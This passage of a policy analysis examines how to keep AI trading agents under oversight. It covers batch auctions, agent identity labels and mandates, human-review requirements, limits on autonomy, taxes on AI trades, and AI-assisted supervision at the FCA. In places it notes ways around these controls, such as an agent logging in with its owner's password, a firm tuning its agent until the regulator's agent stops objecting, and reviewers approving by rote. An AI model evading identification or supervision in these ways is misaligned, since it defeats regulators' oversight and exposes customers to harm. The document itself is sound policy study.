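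In the earlier race over a stale price, firm A offered 1,000 shares at £10.00, news raised their value to £10.02, and a faster rival, B, made £20 by buying before A could cancel. With an auction every 100 milliseconds, the race goes differently:

1. The news arrives 40 milliseconds into the interval.
2. B's order reaches the exchange 10 microseconds before A's cancellation. Both are in time, and the exchange ignores which came first, so A withdraws the offer and loses nothing.
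3. If A misses the news altogether, B still has to outbid other firms. Say B bids £10.015 for the shares and firm C bids £10.019. C wins at a price between the two bids, and A loses at most £5.

B's lead now matters only if the news arrives just before the deadline, so that B's order makes it and A's cancellation misses it by less than 10 microseconds. That window is 10 microseconds in every 100,000, so the chance is one in 10,000. B used to catch 50,000 stale offers a year, worth £1 million. With auctions it would catch about five, worth £100, so it would have no reason to pay £400,000 a year for a faster connection.

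Auctions held every tenth of a second would not return decisions to people, because that interval is shorter than a person's reaction time. To allow a ten-minute human review, an exchange would have to hold its auctions at least ten minutes apart, and investors would have no up-to-date price in between. A firm with better forecasts would also keep its advantage, because it would still know what to bid.

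Traders could avoid the auctions by using another exchange, at home or abroad, that still matched orders continuously. Exchanges have little reason to switch first, because they sell the fast connections. Most already use auctions to open and close the trading day, and Cboe runs short auctions in Europe as an alternative to ordinary trading, but continuous trading remains the norm. Taiwan's stock exchange did the opposite in 2020, replacing auctions held every few seconds with continuous trading.

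### Knowing whose agent is trading

Banks have to check who their customers are, and some in the industry want a similar "know your agent" check for software that acts on a customer's behalf. Barr warned that a bank may be unable to confirm that a customer has authorised an agent trying to use their account. Business Quarter reports that some financial institutions have responded by restricting outside agents' access to accounts.

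Mills recommends that the FCA consider minimum conditions for consumers' agents. Each agent would be linked to a verified identity and have a mandate that a firm could check. The mandate would state what the agent may do, within what limits, and how the customer can withdraw permission. It might let a saver's agent move up to £5,000 a month between savings accounts but not buy shares. Mills proposes developing the standards as part of Open Finance, the UK's plan for sharing customers' financial data securely, and accepts that agents may spread before the standards are ready.

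For trading, the most valuable addition would be the name and version of the model. EU rules already require investment firms to record which person or algorithm was responsible for a decision to trade. But if 60 firms use their own codes for agents built on one model, a supervisor sees 60 separate algorithms. A common label would let the supervisor see that the agents share a model, and would make it possible to stop only the agents built on that model.

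Labels cost firms money and reveal something about how they trade, so supervisors would have to keep them confidential. Small AI suppliers might struggle to get approval, which would favour large ones and increase the concentration that makes agents act alike. An agent could most easily evade the system by logging in with its owner's password and passing as a person. A trader could also send orders through a broker in a country that did not require labels, unless exchanges refused unlabelled orders from everyone.

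Identifying the agent that made a trade also does not explain why the trade was made. Mondaq gives the example of an executive with a £1 million portfolio, including £250,000 of the employer's shares, who tells an agent to keep those shares below 25% of the total. After learning privately that the next results will be bad, the executive moves £200,000 of cash out of the portfolio. The shares now make up 31%, so the agent sells. The agent has a valid identity and has obeyed its mandate, so only the record of who moved the cash, and what they knew, could reveal the insider dealing.

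### Required oversight, limits on autonomy and taxes

Kulveit and colleagues, who argued that competition would gradually disempower people, go further than most financial regulators. They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting AI's autonomy and its ownership of assets, and taxing AI-generated revenue, partly to pay for human participation.

A legal requirement for human review would apply to every fund, so none would lose profit to a rival that skipped the review. But prices would take longer to reflect news, clients would pay for the reviewers, and decisions could get worse where reviewers introduce more errors than they catch. A fund could avoid the rule by moving abroad, so it would work better as a condition of trading on an exchange. Even then, foreign traders could still bet on the same shares through contracts elsewhere. The EU's AI Act imposes no such requirement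 on trading.

Limits on autonomy could cap how much an agent may trade in an hour without approval. A cap would restrain a runaway agent, but it could also stop a sound one from buying in a crash, when buyers are most needed. Firms could get around the cap by dividing trades among several agents, unless it applied to the whole firm. The FSB recommends limits of this kind but leaves their size to firms.

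A ban on AI owning assets would change little by itself, because an AI system is not a legal person and so generally cannot own shares or a bank account in its own name. But it can run a company that owns them while a human director signs what it drafts. If one country required directors to show that they made the decisions themselves, the company could register in another. Cryptocurrency is harder to control, because whoever holds the password-like key to an account can spend the money, and software can hold a key.

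A tax could give firms a reason to keep human review without forcing them to. Take the fund whose signal would earn £50,000 if it traded at once and less if a person reviewed the order for ten minutes. If the government taxed only unreviewed AI trades, the fund would keep the reviewer once the tax cost more than the delay. Leaving aside the reviewer's pay and any errors caught, the rate needed depends on how long the signal lasts:

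| Profit halves every | Cost of a ten-minute review | Tax rate at which review pays |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | £37,500 | 75% |
| 1 hour | about £5,500 | 11% |
| 1 day | about £240 | 0.5% |

A modest tax could therefore protect review in slower trading, where review costs little, but only a very high one would bring people back to fast trading. The larger problem is that the fund could avoid the tax by paying someone to click "approve". Unless the government also tested whether reviewers caught errors, it would be rewarding funds for using reviewers who have no influence. A tax on all AI revenue, reviewed or not, would avoid this problem and could raise money for people who lost work, but it wouldn't encourage review. Tax officials would also have to decide how much of a fund's revenue came from AI when people and several models had all contributed.

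Sweden taxed share trades from 1984 to 1991, and by 1990 more than half of the trading in Swedish shares had moved to London. The UK's 0.5% tax on share purchases has lasted much longer because it applies to UK companies' shares wherever the buyer lives. A tax on AI would be closer to Sweden's, since a firm can run its models and book its profits almost anywhere. None of Mills's seven priority recommendations is a tax on AI or a limit on what AI may own.

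### When supervisors use AI too

Supervisors will probably need AI to enforce any of these measures. Mills recommends that the FCA build an "agentic supervisory model", in which AI agents check firms' submissions, request information and look for patterns across the market. One argument for this is that combined data can reveal problems too small for any single firm to notice. Suppose an update to a widely used model raises monthly complaints at each of 200 lenders from 10 to 12. No lender would notice, because its monthly count typically varies by about 3 anyway. But the total across all 200 would rise from 2,000 to 2,400, and chance alone typically moves that total by only about 45.

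In this plan, the FCA's AI would go no further than the approver level on Mills's scale. An agent could draft a request to a lender or propose an investigation, but a person would have to authorise it, and people would make all enforcement decisions. The FCA can keep to this limit more easily than a trading firm can, because it won't lose customers to a faster rival while a person reviews a request. But it could run short of staff. A supervisor with 200 drafted requests to review in a day would have about two minutes for each, and might approve them as readily as Citigroup's trader dismissed the warnings.

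Shared models are another weakness. If the FCA's agent and a bank's agent run on the same model, both may miss the same error, and an outage could stop the bank's trading and the FCA's monitoring at the same time. Mills also expects firms' agents to communicate directly with the FCA's. A firm could then adjust its agent until the FCA's agent stopped raising objections, even if customers were no safer.

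People would have the least time to exercise judgement during a crash. In 2010, the Chicago exchange paused trading four and a half minutes into the steepest fall, too soon for any committee to have met. People would have to choose the trigger for a market-wide stop beforehand and leave software to apply it, so their control would depend on how well they had chosen and tested the trigger. They would have more time to decide when to restart trading.

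For slower problems, the FCA could have some staff work without AI, investigating a random sample of firms and comparing their findings with the agents'. The sample would have to include firms the agents had rated as safe, because a supervisor who investigates only the agents' warnings won't find the problems they miss.
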